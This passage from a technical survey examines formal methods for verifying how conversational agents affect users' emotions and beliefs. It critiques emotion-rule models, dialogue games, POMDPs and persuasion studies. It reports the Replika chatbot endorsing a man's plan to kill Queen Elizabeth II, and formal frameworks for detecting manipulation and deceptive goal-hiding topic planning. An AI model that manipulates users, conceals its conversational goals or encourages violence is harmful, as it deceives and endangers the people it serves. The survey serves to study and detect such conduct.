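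The definition is also too strict. When need consistency is high or undecided, it forbids all three possible values of goal consistency (low, undecided and high) in the next state, so 72 of the 108 states have no successor.

The accompanying program code suggests an explanation. In the code, low goal consistency forbids high need consistency at the next step, whereas in the definition, high need consistency forbids low goal consistency. The code's version makes more sense and blocks the step from distress to sadness. But it also prevents goal consistency from rising from low to undecided, although according to its comment it should only prevent decreases.

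The utilitarian theorem has a similar gap. Control potential is supposed to stay high, but the definition allows it to fall when users hold themselves accountable. These problems can all be fixed, and a simple search of the 108 states would have found both counterexamples.

### Predicting people or constraining the agent

Even with correct rules, it would be unclear what forbidding an emotion means, because a rule can remove Fear from the model's trajectories without stopping a person from being afraid. In the classical method, designers describe how the system behaves and then search for a run that violates the property being checked. If they build that property into the transition rules instead, the search can't find a violation, whatever real users do.

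One hedonic rule shows why these rules make poor predictions. If goal consistency is low at one step, the rule forbids high control potential at the next. An angry user has both, so the rule predicts that nobody stays angry for two steps in a row, but people plainly do. If the rule instead constrains the agent, the agent must end the user's anger with its next message, which may be impossible.

Brännström and Nieves mostly describe the rules as constraints on the agent. They suggest that a BDI agent use a belief graph to filter its plans before adopting one as an intention. But they say the graph also creates a theory of mind of the human, and they expect it to capture human mental states and dynamics, which would make the graph a prediction about the human.

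The filter is a reasonable use of the rules, but it depends on the influence rules being right. For example, if they omit the fact that bad news causes fear, the agent will break the news and the user will become afraid, whereas with that rule the agent would withhold the news or look for another plan. The forbidding rules define what the agent must avoid but not how people react, so they don't help identify the unknown transition rules.

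The ambiguity causes trouble when a theory is inconsistent. Suppose the log shows that the agent broke the news and the user replied that they were scared. If the designers add both facts as observations, the solver finds no trajectory. It returns this same result whether the agent did something it shouldn't have, the theory is wrong about how people's emotions change, or the designers misjudged the user's state at the start.

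An inconsistent theory can also make contradictory claims appear proven. In C-MT, a query can check whether something holds in every trajectory that fits the theory. If no trajectory fits, the query will confirm both that the user is never afraid and that the user is always afraid. The possible-worlds models had the same problem when a user had no possible worlds left and therefore believed everything. Designers who use C-MT must check that the theory is consistent before they rely on such an answer.

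It would be safer to compute trajectories from the influence rules alone and check the forbidding rules afterwards. The trajectory from Hope to Fear would then appear as a counterexample, like the reminder that kept sounding after the user took the pill. If no trajectory fits the observations even without the forbidding rules, the designers know that the influence rules or the observations are wrong.

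Brännström and Nieves themselves assign a type to each remark in the conversation between a chatbot and the man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and they write an influence rule for each type. The man starts in the state Anger.

| Remark | Speaker | State afterwards | Reported hedonic verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| commitment to the killing | man | Guilt | violation |
| endorsement ("That's very wise") | chatbot | Pride | satisfied |
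| request for justification | man | Hope | satisfied |
| attribution of good training | chatbot | Pride | satisfied |
| challenge | man | Hope | satisfied |
| affirmation ("Yes, you can") | chatbot | Joy | satisfied |

All six steps violate the utilitarian rules. The only hedonic violation comes from the man's own remark, which no constraint on the chatbot could have prevented. Brännström and Nieves conclude that the chatbot consistently kept the man feeling good and avoided confrontation, and that such a pattern could help to recognise unsafe influence. Their description of the chatbot's remarks seems fair, but it also means that a chatbot could satisfy the hedonic standard with every remark while encouraging an assassination.

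The verdicts are questionable. All six steps violate the hedonic rules as the paper defines them, but none violates the invariant. The reported verdicts fit the version in the code, where need consistency must not be high right after goal consistency was low. Yet the experiments' hedonic plan from frustration to joy ends with a change that counts as a violation here, in which goal consistency rises from low to high while need consistency stays high. The influence rules are stipulations too. Nobody measured whether "That's very wise" made the man proud, and a different rule for endorsements would give him a different sequence of emotions.

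### A therapy session as a probabilistic machine

C-MT has no probabilities, and handling uncertainty is left to future work. *Do You Understand How I Feel?* (Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) takes its transition rules from recorded conversations rather than from a theory. It proposes a way to check the empathy of therapy chatbots and reports first results from a prototype.

Their model of a session consists of two stochastic hybrid automata, one for the patient and one for the therapist, who may be a person or a chatbot. These are transition systems in which the choice between transitions is probabilistic and some quantities change continuously between transitions. Each location in an automaton represents a phase of the session. During a phase, the patient's valence, which measures how pleasant or unpleasant their feelings are, changes according to an equation for that phase. When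 the time for the phase is up, the speaker performs a dialogue act, such as asking a question, and the session moves to the next phase.

The probabilities are frequencies in the data. Suppose the therapists in the recordings asked a question 60 per cent of the time in a certain phase, and 30 per cent of these questions led to a phase of reflection. The automaton then takes this route with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

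Dettori and colleagues took the phases and acts from MEMO, a collection of counselling conversations. They took the durations of the utterances from IEMOCAP, a collection of recorded dialogues with emotion labels, and estimated the patients' valence with a language model trained on the same collection. How reliable such estimates are is a separate question. They compared the automaton with test conversations and judged that it captures the main patterns of the dialogue well.

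They then used statistical model checking to estimate how often simulated sessions meet three requirements under three strategies for choosing the therapist's next act. The high-valence strategy picks the act expected to improve the patient's valence the most. The data-driven strategy picks acts with the same frequencies as in the recordings, and the random strategy picks any act. The table gives the estimated probabilities in per cent.

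| Requirement | High valence | Random | Data-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| The therapist uses sympathetic reasoning at some point | 74–84 | 67–77 | 67–77 |
| The session ends with valence above a threshold | 20–29 | 17–26 | 10–19 |
| Valence stays above the threshold for a minimum time | 94–100 | 86–95 | 91–99 |

Dettori and colleagues conclude that the high-valence strategy satisfies all three requirements with higher probability than the other strategies. The intervals give this only modest support because they overlap in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the comparison between the high-valence and data-driven strategies on the ending of the session. Further simulation would narrow the intervals and could show whether the conclusion holds for this model.

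More runs would not make the model predict patients' responses more accurately, because counsellors choose what to say for reasons that the automaton doesn't record. If they offer interpretations mainly to patients who are ready to hear them, interpretations will look helpful in the data, and a chatbot that offers them to everyone will get worse results than the simulation predicts.

Random choices did at least as well as copying the human counsellors at ending the session on a positive note. Dettori and colleagues suggest that raising valence is not a counsellor's only aim, which is a more plausible explanation than that the counsellors were bad at their job. They define empathy as the ability to match another person's affective state, yet two of their three requirements measure only whether the patient feels good. A therapist who cheers up a grieving patient by changing the subject could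 satisfy both without matching the patient's feelings.

### Payoffs that depend on expectations

Neither model records what the person expected. Nausea may alarm a user who expected no side effects but hardly trouble one the agent had warned about it. Psychological games can represent this difference, because a player's payoff depends on both what happens and what the players expected to happen. Economists have used such games to study guilt and disappointment. In *Expectation vs. Reality*, Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Santos propose methods for solving these games. They implement the methods in PRISM-games, a verification tool for games that involve chance, and apply them to examples such as human behaviour in traffic.

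The investment game shows how Alice's expectations can affect Bob. Suppose Alice expects Bob to split the 40 dollars evenly with probability p, Bob knows this, and he feels guilty if he disappoints her. For every dollar she expected but doesn't get, his guilt is as bad for him as losing two dollars.

If Bob shares, he has 20 dollars and no guilt. If he keeps the money, Alice gets 20p dollars less than she expected on average, so his payoff is 40 − 2 × 20p = 40 − 40p. Sharing is better for him whenever p is greater than 0.5. Bob will therefore share if Alice is sure that he will, and her investment pays off, but he would keep the money if she were sure of that instead, so she would be right not to invest.

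Both outcomes are equilibria, in which nobody gains by acting differently and everybody's expectations are correct. The available actions, the money and Bob's sensitivity to guilt are the same in both, so they don't determine whether the property "Bob shares if Alice invests" holds. A verifier has to check every equilibrium or justify choosing one. An agent could also move Alice and Bob to the equilibrium in which Bob shares by convincing both of them that he is expected to.

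To use such a game for the medication assistant, the designers would need to measure how strongly a disappointed expectation affects each user. They would also have to drop the requirement that expectations are correct, because it excludes the user who takes the first pill without expecting any nausea.

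## Treating a dialogue as a sequence of formal moves

The model of therapy sessions sorts everything a counsellor says into a few dialogue acts, and the emotional analysis of the chatbot sorts its remarks into types such as endorsement and affirmation. A dialogue game also has a formal set of permitted conversational moves, but adds rules for who may make each move, when, and with what effect. Philosophers have used such games to study faulty reasoning, and computer scientists use them to program conversations between agents.

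### Moves, turns and commitments

A move has a speaker, a type and a content, as in ⟨agent, assert, "the drug is safe"⟩. Each party also has a record of its commitments, which here are the claims it has made or accepted. A simple game for the medication assistant could have four types of move:

| Move | When a party may make it | Effect on that party's record |
|---|---|---|
| assert a claim | the claim is not on its record | adds the claim |
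| challenge a claim ("why?") | the claim is on the other party's record | none |
| concede a claim | the claim is on the other party's record but not its own | adds the claim |
| retract a claim | the claim is on its own record | removes the claim |

Suppose the agent asserts that the drug is safe, the user asks why, the agent asserts that few people in the trials fell ill, and the user concedes that the drug is safe. The agent's record now has two claims and the user's has one.

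*Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2019) expresses such rules as a legal-move function, which takes the conversation so far and returns the set of moves allowed next. The dialogue ends when that set is empty. Other games end with a particular move. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), a person and a program take turns, with the person asking questions and the program explaining, until the person makes the move "understand". A program can check that the person made this move, but it cannot check whether the person understood the explanation.

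If the rules depend only on the two records and on whose turn it is, the game is a small transition system. With two claims, each record can hold any of 2² = 4 sets of claims, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. Ten claims give about 2.1 million states, which a model checker can still search. The unlimited growth in states that makes epistemic planning undecidable does not occur here, because the records contain no beliefs about beliefs.

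The conversation can still go on forever, because the user can keep asking why and the agent can keep asserting and retracting the same claim. *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (2023), which models two agents arguing about a vaccine, explicitly allows an infinite dialogue history. Designers who want every conversation to end need a rule that guarantees it, such as a ban on repeating a move.

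### What checking a protocol proves

In *Model Checking Agent Dialogues*, Walton (2004) used a model checker to look for faults in the rules of a conversation. His example is a negotiation between two programs. The seller makes an offer, and the buyer can accept it, reject it or propose another price, to which the seller can respond in the same three ways. Walton wrote the protocol in a small language called MAP and translated it into the input language of Spin, the model checker that Stocker later used for Bob's home.

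The protocol doesn't specify how the parties make decisions. Whenever one of them has to decide, the protocol calls a separate procedure, which might check the other party's reputation or follow a bargaining strategy. The translation replaces each procedure with an arbitrary choice between success and failure, and Spin explores both outcomes. The result therefore covers every buyer and seller who follow the protocol, however they reason.

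Spin checked whether every negotiation comes to a proper end, and found one that doesn't. The seller calls a procedure to get its starting price. Walton had assumed that this call always works, but in the translation it could fail, and then the seller stops and the buyer waits indefinitely. He added a type of procedure that cannot fail, and the corrected protocol passed. This repair assumes that the seller's real procedure always returns a price, so someone has to make sure that it does.

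The proof also depends on a 50-cycle limit. Walton set it to keep the search within one gigabyte of memory, since two programs that kept rejecting each other's proposals could negotiate forever. Spin therefore verified that no negotiation gets stuck within 50 cycles, but not that the parties would eventually stop bargaining without the limit.

Spin could not check for a particular outcome, such as a sale, because every decision in the model can go either way. Walton verified some protocol-specific properties by writing the decision procedures by hand, but the proof again relies on knowing how the parties decide.

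Protocol checking could still be useful for the medication assistant. Designers could prove that the agent always asks about alcohol before it says that the drug is safe, and that it never leaves a question unanswered. These properties concern the order of the moves, so they hold whether the user is confused or attentive. The proof would not show what any user believes. Walton translates FIPA's "inform" message by treating the belief that the sender must hold as one more external procedure, which avoids Wooldridge's question of when a program has a belief.

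### Adding beliefs to the game

To recognise manipulation, Brännström and colleagues add beliefs to a dialogue game. They start with a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which consists of a finite set of arguments, the attack and support relations between them, and a base score from 0 to 1 for each argument. A strength function then adjusts each score to account for the argument's supporters and attackers.

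*Formal Verification of Manipulation in Human-Agent Interaction*, a poster by Brännström, Sakama and Nieves on the same framework, uses a simple strength function that adds the strength of each supporter to the base score and subtracts that of each attacker. If "the drug is safe" has a base score of 0.3, and its only supporter is "few people in the trials fell ill" with a strength of 0.4, its strength is 0.7. The poster's example contains strengths as high as 2.0, but the formal definition allows none above 1, so the function needs a cap to fit the definition.

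Each party also has a belief set, which at each step can contain belief or disbelief in any argument, attack or support. A party that asserts a claim is truthful if it believes the claim, lies if it disbelieves it, and bluffs if it does neither.

Two axioms specify how beliefs change. The support axiom, which anxious patients may or may not follow, states that unopposed support for a claim produces belief in it. Conversely, the attack axiom states that a person who believes p, believes that p attacks q, and believes in no support for q will disbelieve q at the next step. An inertia rule preserves all other beliefs.

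Suppose a user believes that a drug is safe, then hears from a friend who got a rash from it. If the user believes the friend and considers the rash a reason to think the drug unsafe, the attack axiom makes the user disbelieve that it is safe. But the axiom, as Brännström and colleagues write it, no longer applies if the user also thinks that a doctor's approval would support the drug's safety. This holds even if no doctor has approved the drug, because the axiom's condition concerns the support relation and not the supporting argument. By inertia, the user then continues to believe that the drug is safe. Under these axioms, people who see possible reasons on both sides therefore never change their minds, however convincing the new argument is.

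A party's beliefs also affect the strengths of arguments. Believing an argument acts as an extra supporter, disbelieving it acts as an extra attacker, and attacks and supports that the party disbelieves are removed. If the resulting strength crosses a threshold θ between two steps, the party has changed its belief.

### A verdict of manipulation

The worked example is the exchange between the chatbot and the man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Its four arguments each have a base score of 0.3, and θ is also 0.3. The chatbot's endorsement supports the man's statement about his purpose, his question "Why's that?" attacks the endorsement, and the chatbot's answer attacks the question. This table gives the strength, for the man, of the claim that the killing is his purpose.

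| Step | Move | Does he believe it is his purpose? | Does he believe it is wise? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | man: it's my purpose | no | no | 0.2 |
| 1 | chatbot: that's very wise | no | yes | 0.2 |
| 2 | man: why's that? | yes | yes | 0.8 |
| 3 | chatbot: you are very well trained | yes | no | 0.4 |
| 4–5 | both close the dialogue | yes | yes | 0.8 |

The extended abstract doesn't give the weight of a belief, but a weight of 0.1 reproduces every number if no strength falls below zero and each new remark counts from the next step on. At step 0, for example, the man's disbelief lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.2. At step 2, he believes in both his purpose and the endorsement, so each is worth 0.4, and together they give 0.8.

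Because the base score equals the threshold, an argument that nobody has an opinion about scores exactly at the threshold. Any belief moves it above the threshold and any disbelief moves it below, however small the weight. The number at step 0 therefore only reflects the disbelief that the modellers put in.

Manipulation requires three conditions to hold for the same argument:

- *Belief change*: the target's belief in the argument crosses the threshold.
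- *Concealment*: the target believes in a chain of at least two attacks or supports from the manipulator's remark to the argument, but not in a direct link between them.
- *Intent*: the manipulator believes that the target will believe the argument at the next step.

Brännström and colleagues conclude that the chatbot successfully manipulated the man into believing the argument "that's very wise", which he disbelieves at step 3 and believes at step 4. Their conclusion is therefore only that the chatbot manipulated him into thinking his plan was wise, not that it gave him the plan.

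But the axioms don't produce the step that decides the verdict. After the chatbot answers, the attack axiom makes the man give up his objection. No axiom then restores his belief in the endorsement, because no argument in the model supports it and inertia would preserve his disbelief. The modellers add the restored belief to his belief set by hand. They list axioms for indirect support and defence as future work, and such an axiom could supply this step.

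The other two conditions are also fragile. The man's question attacked the endorsement. The answer "I know that you are very well trained" counts as concealment because it defeats that question and the man sees no direct link from the answer to the endorsement. He read every word, so nothing was hidden in the ordinary sense. An honest pharmacist who answers "why?" with a reason could satisfy the same definition. People usually understand the answer to a "why" question as a direct reason, and if the man took this answer as a direct reason for calling the plan wise, there would be no concealment.

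Intent depends on what the chatbot believes the man will believe next. The transcript contains no evidence of this belief, and even if the chatbot had it, expecting an outcome is different from intending it. For example, a medication agent may expect a nervous user to misunderstand a warning without wanting that to happen.

The table below shows how the verdict responds to a single change in the model.

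| Change to the model | Verdict on "that's very wise" |
|---|---|
| He believed in his purpose from the start | manipulation |
| The chatbot believed its own endorsement | manipulation, without the lie |
| The chatbot expected nothing about his beliefs | no manipulation (no intent) |
| He took the answer as a direct reason for the endorsement | no manipulation (no concealment) |
| His disbelief at step 3 persists by inertia | no manipulation (no belief change) |
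| "Why's that?" was a question and not an objection | no manipulation (no belief change) |

The change in the last row would be easy to make in a richer dialogue game. This game has only the moves open, assert and close, so the man's question has to be an assertion. In the medication game, a challenge adds nothing to a party's record, and a user can ask why without giving up a belief.

### What the court found

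The court had far more evidence about the man's beliefs than the model is based on. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, found that the man had conceived of killing the Queen earlier in 2021. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika, the app that provided the chatbot, on 2 December. This timeline is hard to reconcile with a model in which he disbelieves in his purpose until the chatbot endorses it.

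One psychiatrist thought that the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions, and another thought that his mental state made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. If they were right, the chatbot strengthened a belief he already held. Starting the example with that belief gives strengths of 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. These values never cross the threshold of 0.3, so the framework records no change in his belief about his purpose. A definition of belief change that also counted large increases in strength would detect this reinforcement.

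The chatbot had also told him on 11 December that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered this in the castle grounds two weeks later, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. Under the attack axiom, a remark that he believed and regarded as an objection would have changed his mind at the next step. To represent the two-week delay, the modellers would have to specify when he began to see the remark as an objection. BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reports that the two exchanged more than 5,000 messages, and the example models four of them.

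### Hiding the goal of a conversation

A party can also hide the purpose of a conversation. *A Formal Framework for Deceptive Topic Planning in Information-Seeking Dialogues* (Brännström, Dignum and Nieves, 2023) describes goal-hiding dialogues, in which an agent postpones a sensitive question until the person seems willing to discuss it. Nurses do something similar when they start with lighter topics to build trust.

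The agent can open and close topics, and the person replies by asserting beliefs. Each topic has a willingness score from 0 to 1, and the agent may open a topic only if its score lies within a set range. Suppose the range is 0.4 to 0.8, and an elderly person's scores are 0.6 for grandchildren and 0.2 for loneliness. The agent starts with grandchildren. If the person mentions missing them, the agent infers that the two topics are connected and may raise its estimate for loneliness to 0.5, which allows it to open that topic. The upper limit is meant to prevent the agent from promoting a topic too much.

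Another rule requires that the willingness score for the goal topic never fall during the dialogue. The agent can't guarantee this through its own moves alone, because the person may say something that lowers the score. The scores are also the agent's estimates, so a proof that the agent respected them doesn't establish that the person was willing.

Brännström and colleagues describe goal-hiding as a type of deceptive strategy and ask whether the same representation could help detect deception. The later definition of concealment would not necessarily cover goal-hiding, because that definition concerns missing links between arguments, whereas a goal-hiding agent hides the question it is leading up to.

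### Testing a transcript for contradictions

A verifier can avoid guessing at beliefs by checking only what the parties say. Nieves and colleagues propose to do this for agents that run on a language model. Either a verification agent questions the LLM agent itself, or it observes the LLM agent's conversation with a person. It translates each assertion into a logical rule S ⇝ c, where S is the set of supporting claims and c is the conclusion. The verifier then combines three sets of formulas:

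- Σ_P, the rules of the dialogue;
- Σ_D, all the assertions made in it;
- Σ_V, the properties that the agent should have.

The dialogue passes if no contradiction follows from the three sets together. The rules in Σ_P also catch structural errors. For instance, they require every participant to close the dialogue, so a two-party dialogue must end with two close moves. The paper's own example has only one, so it would fail this check.

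In that example, the LLM agent asserts that p gives q and then that q gives r, while Σ_V requires that r not follow from p. Neither assertion violates the requirement by itself, but together they do, so a filter that examines one message at a time could miss the violation. For the medication assistant, p could be "you had a glass of wine at lunch", q "the alcohol is gone by the evening", and r "you can take the pill tonight".

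Nieves and colleagues leave the choice of logic open, but "r must not follow from p" is hard to write as a formula in classical logic. The formula "if p, then not r" is too weak. It is consistent with the two assertions as long as p is false, so the test passes unless somebody also asserts p. The formula "it is false that if p, then r" is too strong, because in classical logic it means that p is true and r is false. It contradicts the two assertions, but also a user's statement that they had no wine. It would be safer to keep the requirement out of the combined set, add p to the agent's assertions as a temporary assumption, and check whether r follows.

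A transcript also records only one conversation, and the LLM agent may answer differently the next time. *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) had already proposed information-seeking dialogues for checking opaque systems. It uses argumentation theory, not statistics, to decide whether a property holds consistently when a system's answers vary.

### Corrections that look like contradictions

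Σ_D combines all assertions regardless of who made them or when. Suppose the medication agent that called the drug safe with alcohol on Monday admits on Tuesday that it was wrong and the drug isn't safe. If the translation records both statements as plain claims, they contradict each other and the agent fails the test, while an agent that never corrected its mistake would pass. The contradiction would also stay in Σ_D, so the agent would fail every later test in the same conversation.

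The same thing happens when the world changes. "Your dose is due" can be true at eight o'clock and false at nine because the user has taken the pill. Adding a time to each claim solves this, but it can hide real inconsistencies. "Safe with alcohol on Monday" and "unsafe with alcohol on Tuesday" don't contradict each other unless the verifier adds a rule that a drug's safety doesn't change overnight.

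When the verifier observes a conversation with a person, Σ_D also includes that person's assertions. If the user says the drug is dangerous and the agent says it is safe, Σ_D is contradictory simply because they disagree. The simplest fix is to keep a separate record of each party's assertions and test only the agent's for consistency.

A retraction move would handle honest corrections. Nieves and colleagues note that parties can withdraw commitments, but the moves they define are again only open, assert and close. With retraction, the agent would remove Monday's claim from its record before asserting Tuesday's, and the verifier would check the current record for consistency after every move. The rule format S ⇝ c helps because it links a conclusion to its support. If the agent had said that wine with dinner is fine because the drug is safe with alcohol, this conclusion would no longer follow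 once the agent retracted the claim about the drug. The agent would have to retract the claim about wine separately if it had given no reason for it.

Retraction also creates a loophole, because an agent could reverse its advice every day and pass every test by retracting the old advice first. The designers could close it with a property about the whole history, for example that the agent must give a new reason whenever it reverses a claim. A retraction also changes only the agent's record, so a user who read Monday's message but not Tuesday's still believes the drug is safe with alcohol.

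### From sentences to moves

All these checks begin after a person or a program has translated the conversation into moves. The number of possible sentences is unlimited, so no table can list the right move for each one. The person or program has to interpret them, often using what was said earlier. "That's fine" can concede a claim, accept an apology or decline an offer. "Actually, I'd skip the wine" probably retracts earlier advice, although it doesn't mention that advice.

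Even if every move has the right type, the translation can misrepresent the content. Suppose the agent says "you can have a drink with it" and later, without retracting that, says the drug is unsafe with alcohol. If the translation represents "safe with alcohol" and "you can have a drink with it" as unrelated claims a and b, the record contains b and not-a, which are consistent, so the test misses the contradiction. If the translation represents "rarely harmful" and "harmless" as the same claim, the test can report a contradiction that isn't there. In either case, the proof may be logically flawless, but it applies to the translation and not to the actual conversation.

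Small error rates therefore add up, and although many errors don't affect the verdict, one missed "not" can reverse it. If a translator gets 95 per cent of assertions right and its errors are independent, it gets all twenty assertions in a dialogue right only 36 per cent of the time, because 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. In a conversation of 5,000 messages, even 99.9 per cent accuracy would leave about five errors on average, and less than a 1 per cent chance of none. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a translator that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again.

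Nieves and colleagues define their translation function only abstractly and report no accuracy for it. They call for empirical studies of how well formal models capture what real agents do. An overall accuracy figure would not be enough, because the designers would need to know how often the translator misses a violation and how often it reports one that did not occur, measured on conversations like those their users have. If the translator is itself a language model, it may make mistakes similar to those of the agent it checks.

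Designers can avoid part of the problem by having the agent choose a formal move first, then using a template that a pharmacist has approved to turn it into a sentence. The record of the agent's moves is then correct by construction, but the agent loses much of the flexibility that makes language models attractive. The user's replies still need translating into formal moves unless the user answers by pressing buttons, and the buttons may not cover what the user wants to say.

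## Estimating what the user thinks and how talk changes it

Even with a perfect translation of the conversation into moves, the designers of the user model still need to know the user's current mental state, or at least how likely each possible state is. They also need a rule for how each message changes that state. The transcript contains neither, so they have to get both from data about people.

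### A hidden state and its signals

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a transition system in which the acting party cannot see the state. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) defines it by finite sets of states, actions and signals, an initial state and a function δ. In the medication example, the state could be whether the user believes that the drug is safe, the actions are the agent's messages, and the signals are the user's replies. For each state q and message a, δ(q, a)(s, q′) is the probability that the user replies s and ends up in state q′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and message.

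The agent keeps an estimate b, which assigns a probability to every state. After it sends a and receives s, the new probability of q′ is proportional to the sum of b(q) × δ(q, a)(s, q′) over all states q. This is Bayesian inference, the same calculation Bob used to work out whether Alice was active or passive.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the user believing the drug is safe. The user then says "fine, I'll take it". A user who believes the drug is safe says this with probability 0.8, and one who doesn't but wants to be polite says it with probability 0.4. If the exchange doesn't change the user's belief, the agent's new probability is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67.

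The reply doubles the odds. If each reply is independent evidence, two more like it raise the probability to 8/9, or about 0.89. But someone who said "fine" out of politeness on Monday will probably say it again on Tuesday, so the second reply adds very little evidence. If polite users say "fine" exactly as often as convinced ones, the replies don't change the odds, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many there are.

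### Users who talk alike

The designers also need a source for the figures 0.8 and 0.4. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it would lead to different data. Suppose the designers have one reply from each of many users, and 60 per cent of the replies are "fine". The table gives two explanations.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who believe the drug is safe | 50% | 25% |
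| "Fine" among those who believe it | 80% | 90% |
| "Fine" among those who don't | 40% | 50% |
| "Fine" overall | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that a user who says "fine" believes it | 67% | 37.5% |

A and B both fit the replies perfectly, and replies from a million more users would not show which is right. But when a user says "fine", the agent should conclude under A that they probably believe the drug is safe, and under B that they probably don't.

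With three or more replies from each person, statisticians can usually estimate how each of two groups tends to reply, as long as each reply depends only on the person's group. They still can't tell from the replies which group believes the drug is safe. They need other evidence for that, such as whether pills disappear from the box, and even this is imperfect because people take drugs they have doubts about.

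The agent could also ask the user directly. In a POMDP a question is an action, so it can change the state as well as produce a signal. "Are you worried about side effects?" may worry a user who hadn't thought about them. Suppose half of users believe the drug is safe, and the question makes a tenth of them doubt it. If everyone answers honestly, 45 per cent say they believe it. That figure is accurate for users who have just been asked, but too low for those who haven't.

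The designers could estimate how much a question affects users by asking only a random half of them, then comparing the two halves on something they can observe without asking, such as how many users collect their next prescription. This would measure only the question's average effect on behaviour.

### What nobody can compute about hidden states

Suppose all the probabilities are known and we want to check whether any sequence of messages gives the user a false belief about alcohol with a probability above 5 per cent. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) shows that no algorithm can answer every question of this kind. The problem of whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold is undecidable when the plan's length has no fixed limit and the planner has only probabilistic information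 about the state. Limiting the dialogue to twenty turns makes the problem finite.

Some questions remain undecidable even when the required probability is 1. Belly and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always determine whether a strategy exists that avoids certain states from some point onwards with probability 1. Recording only which states are possible, and ignoring their probabilities, simplifies the problem, but Belly and colleagues show that verdicts based on such records can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a trusting user begins to doubt the agent with probability 0.1 each day, never recovers, and says nothing. The user is certain to doubt the agent eventually, but the record lists "trusting or doubting" every day from the first onwards, just as it would for a user who might stay trusting forever.

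They also identify processes for which the simplification works, at least for some properties. In a weakly revealing POMDP, whatever the agent does, the signals so far will leave only one possible state infinitely often, with probability 1. A system that resets itself now and then, and signals the reset, is weakly revealing. A dispenser that counts pills could reveal the state of the dose in this way. Conversation does not reveal the user's belief in this way, because a polite user can say anything that a convinced one can. Even an excellent questionnaire would only make one state very probable, without ruling out all the others.

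Suppose the agent and a carer each see part of what the patient says and does, and the designers want to know whether the two can together guarantee that the patient never mixes the drug with alcohol. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express such claims about what a group can guarantee. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that if the parties have perfect recall but see only part of the state, no algorithm can decide, for every finite model and every ATL formula, whether the formula holds. The proof encodes Turing machines, as Bolander and Andersen's did. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that the problem becomes decidable under hierarchical observation, where the parties can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one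 sees. The agent and the carer meet this condition if the carer can read the agent's full log.

Parties who choose each action using only their current observation are easier to analyse, though still hard. Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, describes exact model checking for such parties as intractable in many real applications, and instead computes a lower and an upper bound on the answer. If the bounds agree, they give the exact answer. Kurpiewski verified some models with millions of states using these methods.

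All these results concern whether a suitable strategy exists. Checking an agent that is already written and has finite memory is easier. The agent and a finite user model with known probabilities together form a finite system without any choices, so designers can find the probability of a violation by solving linear equations. For checking one particular agent, obtaining those probabilities is therefore a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

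### Reading beliefs from text

A language model could estimate the user's state from what the user writes. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used one to label 390,447 messages from nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The model classified each message as endorsing a delusion or not, using the three messages before it as context. Of the users' messages it flagged, two thirds were delusional according to the majority of three human raters (precision 0.67), and it found four fifths of the messages that the raters considered delusional (recall 0.80).

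It flagged 27,677 user messages. If the same rates held throughout, about 9,100 of these were false alarms, and it missed about 4,600 delusional messages. The two kinds of error partly cancel out when estimating how common delusional messages are, but a false alarm can still lead the agent to wrongly treat a user as delusional.

The human raters often disagreed as well. Their agreement on user messages was 0.53, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier can hardly do much better when the raters' labels are treated as the correct answers. Mehta and colleagues also stress that the labels describe what a message contains, not what its author believes. "The drug is safe" would count as an endorsement whether the user believed it, was being polite or was testing the agent.

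Emotions may leave even less trace in text. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which emotion a character in a text adventure game would express next. Their best system was right 26 per cent of the time in settings it had seen in training and 30 per cent of the time in new ones. Language models have improved enormously since then, so those scores are out of date, but humans scored only 27 and 34 per cent on the same task. The text may not contain enough information for even a better model to do well.

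Designers can't directly observe real users' mental states, but they can simulate users whose states they can inspect, and run thousands of conversations overnight. However, according to Mehta and colleagues, tests that use simulated users over several turns rely on implicit theories of how users behave, and more recent tests include an explicit theory of belief change in the simulator's instructions. In both cases, designers are assuming the transition rules they wanted to discover.

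Mehta and colleagues suggest replaying real conversations or training simulators on them. Replay is faithful only until the new agent says something different from the old one, because the recorded user can't react to that. A trained simulator can react, but a simulated patient who sounds natural may still be far easier to reassure than a real one. Designers should therefore check whether simulated users' beliefs change as much as those of people who had the same conversation, and whether the changes last as long.

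### How much a conversation moves people

Researchers can measure how messages change beliefs by assigning conversations at random and recording beliefs before and after. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four such experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group answered the same questions but chatted with an AI about something neutral, so comparing the other groups with it removes any shift caused by the questions alone.

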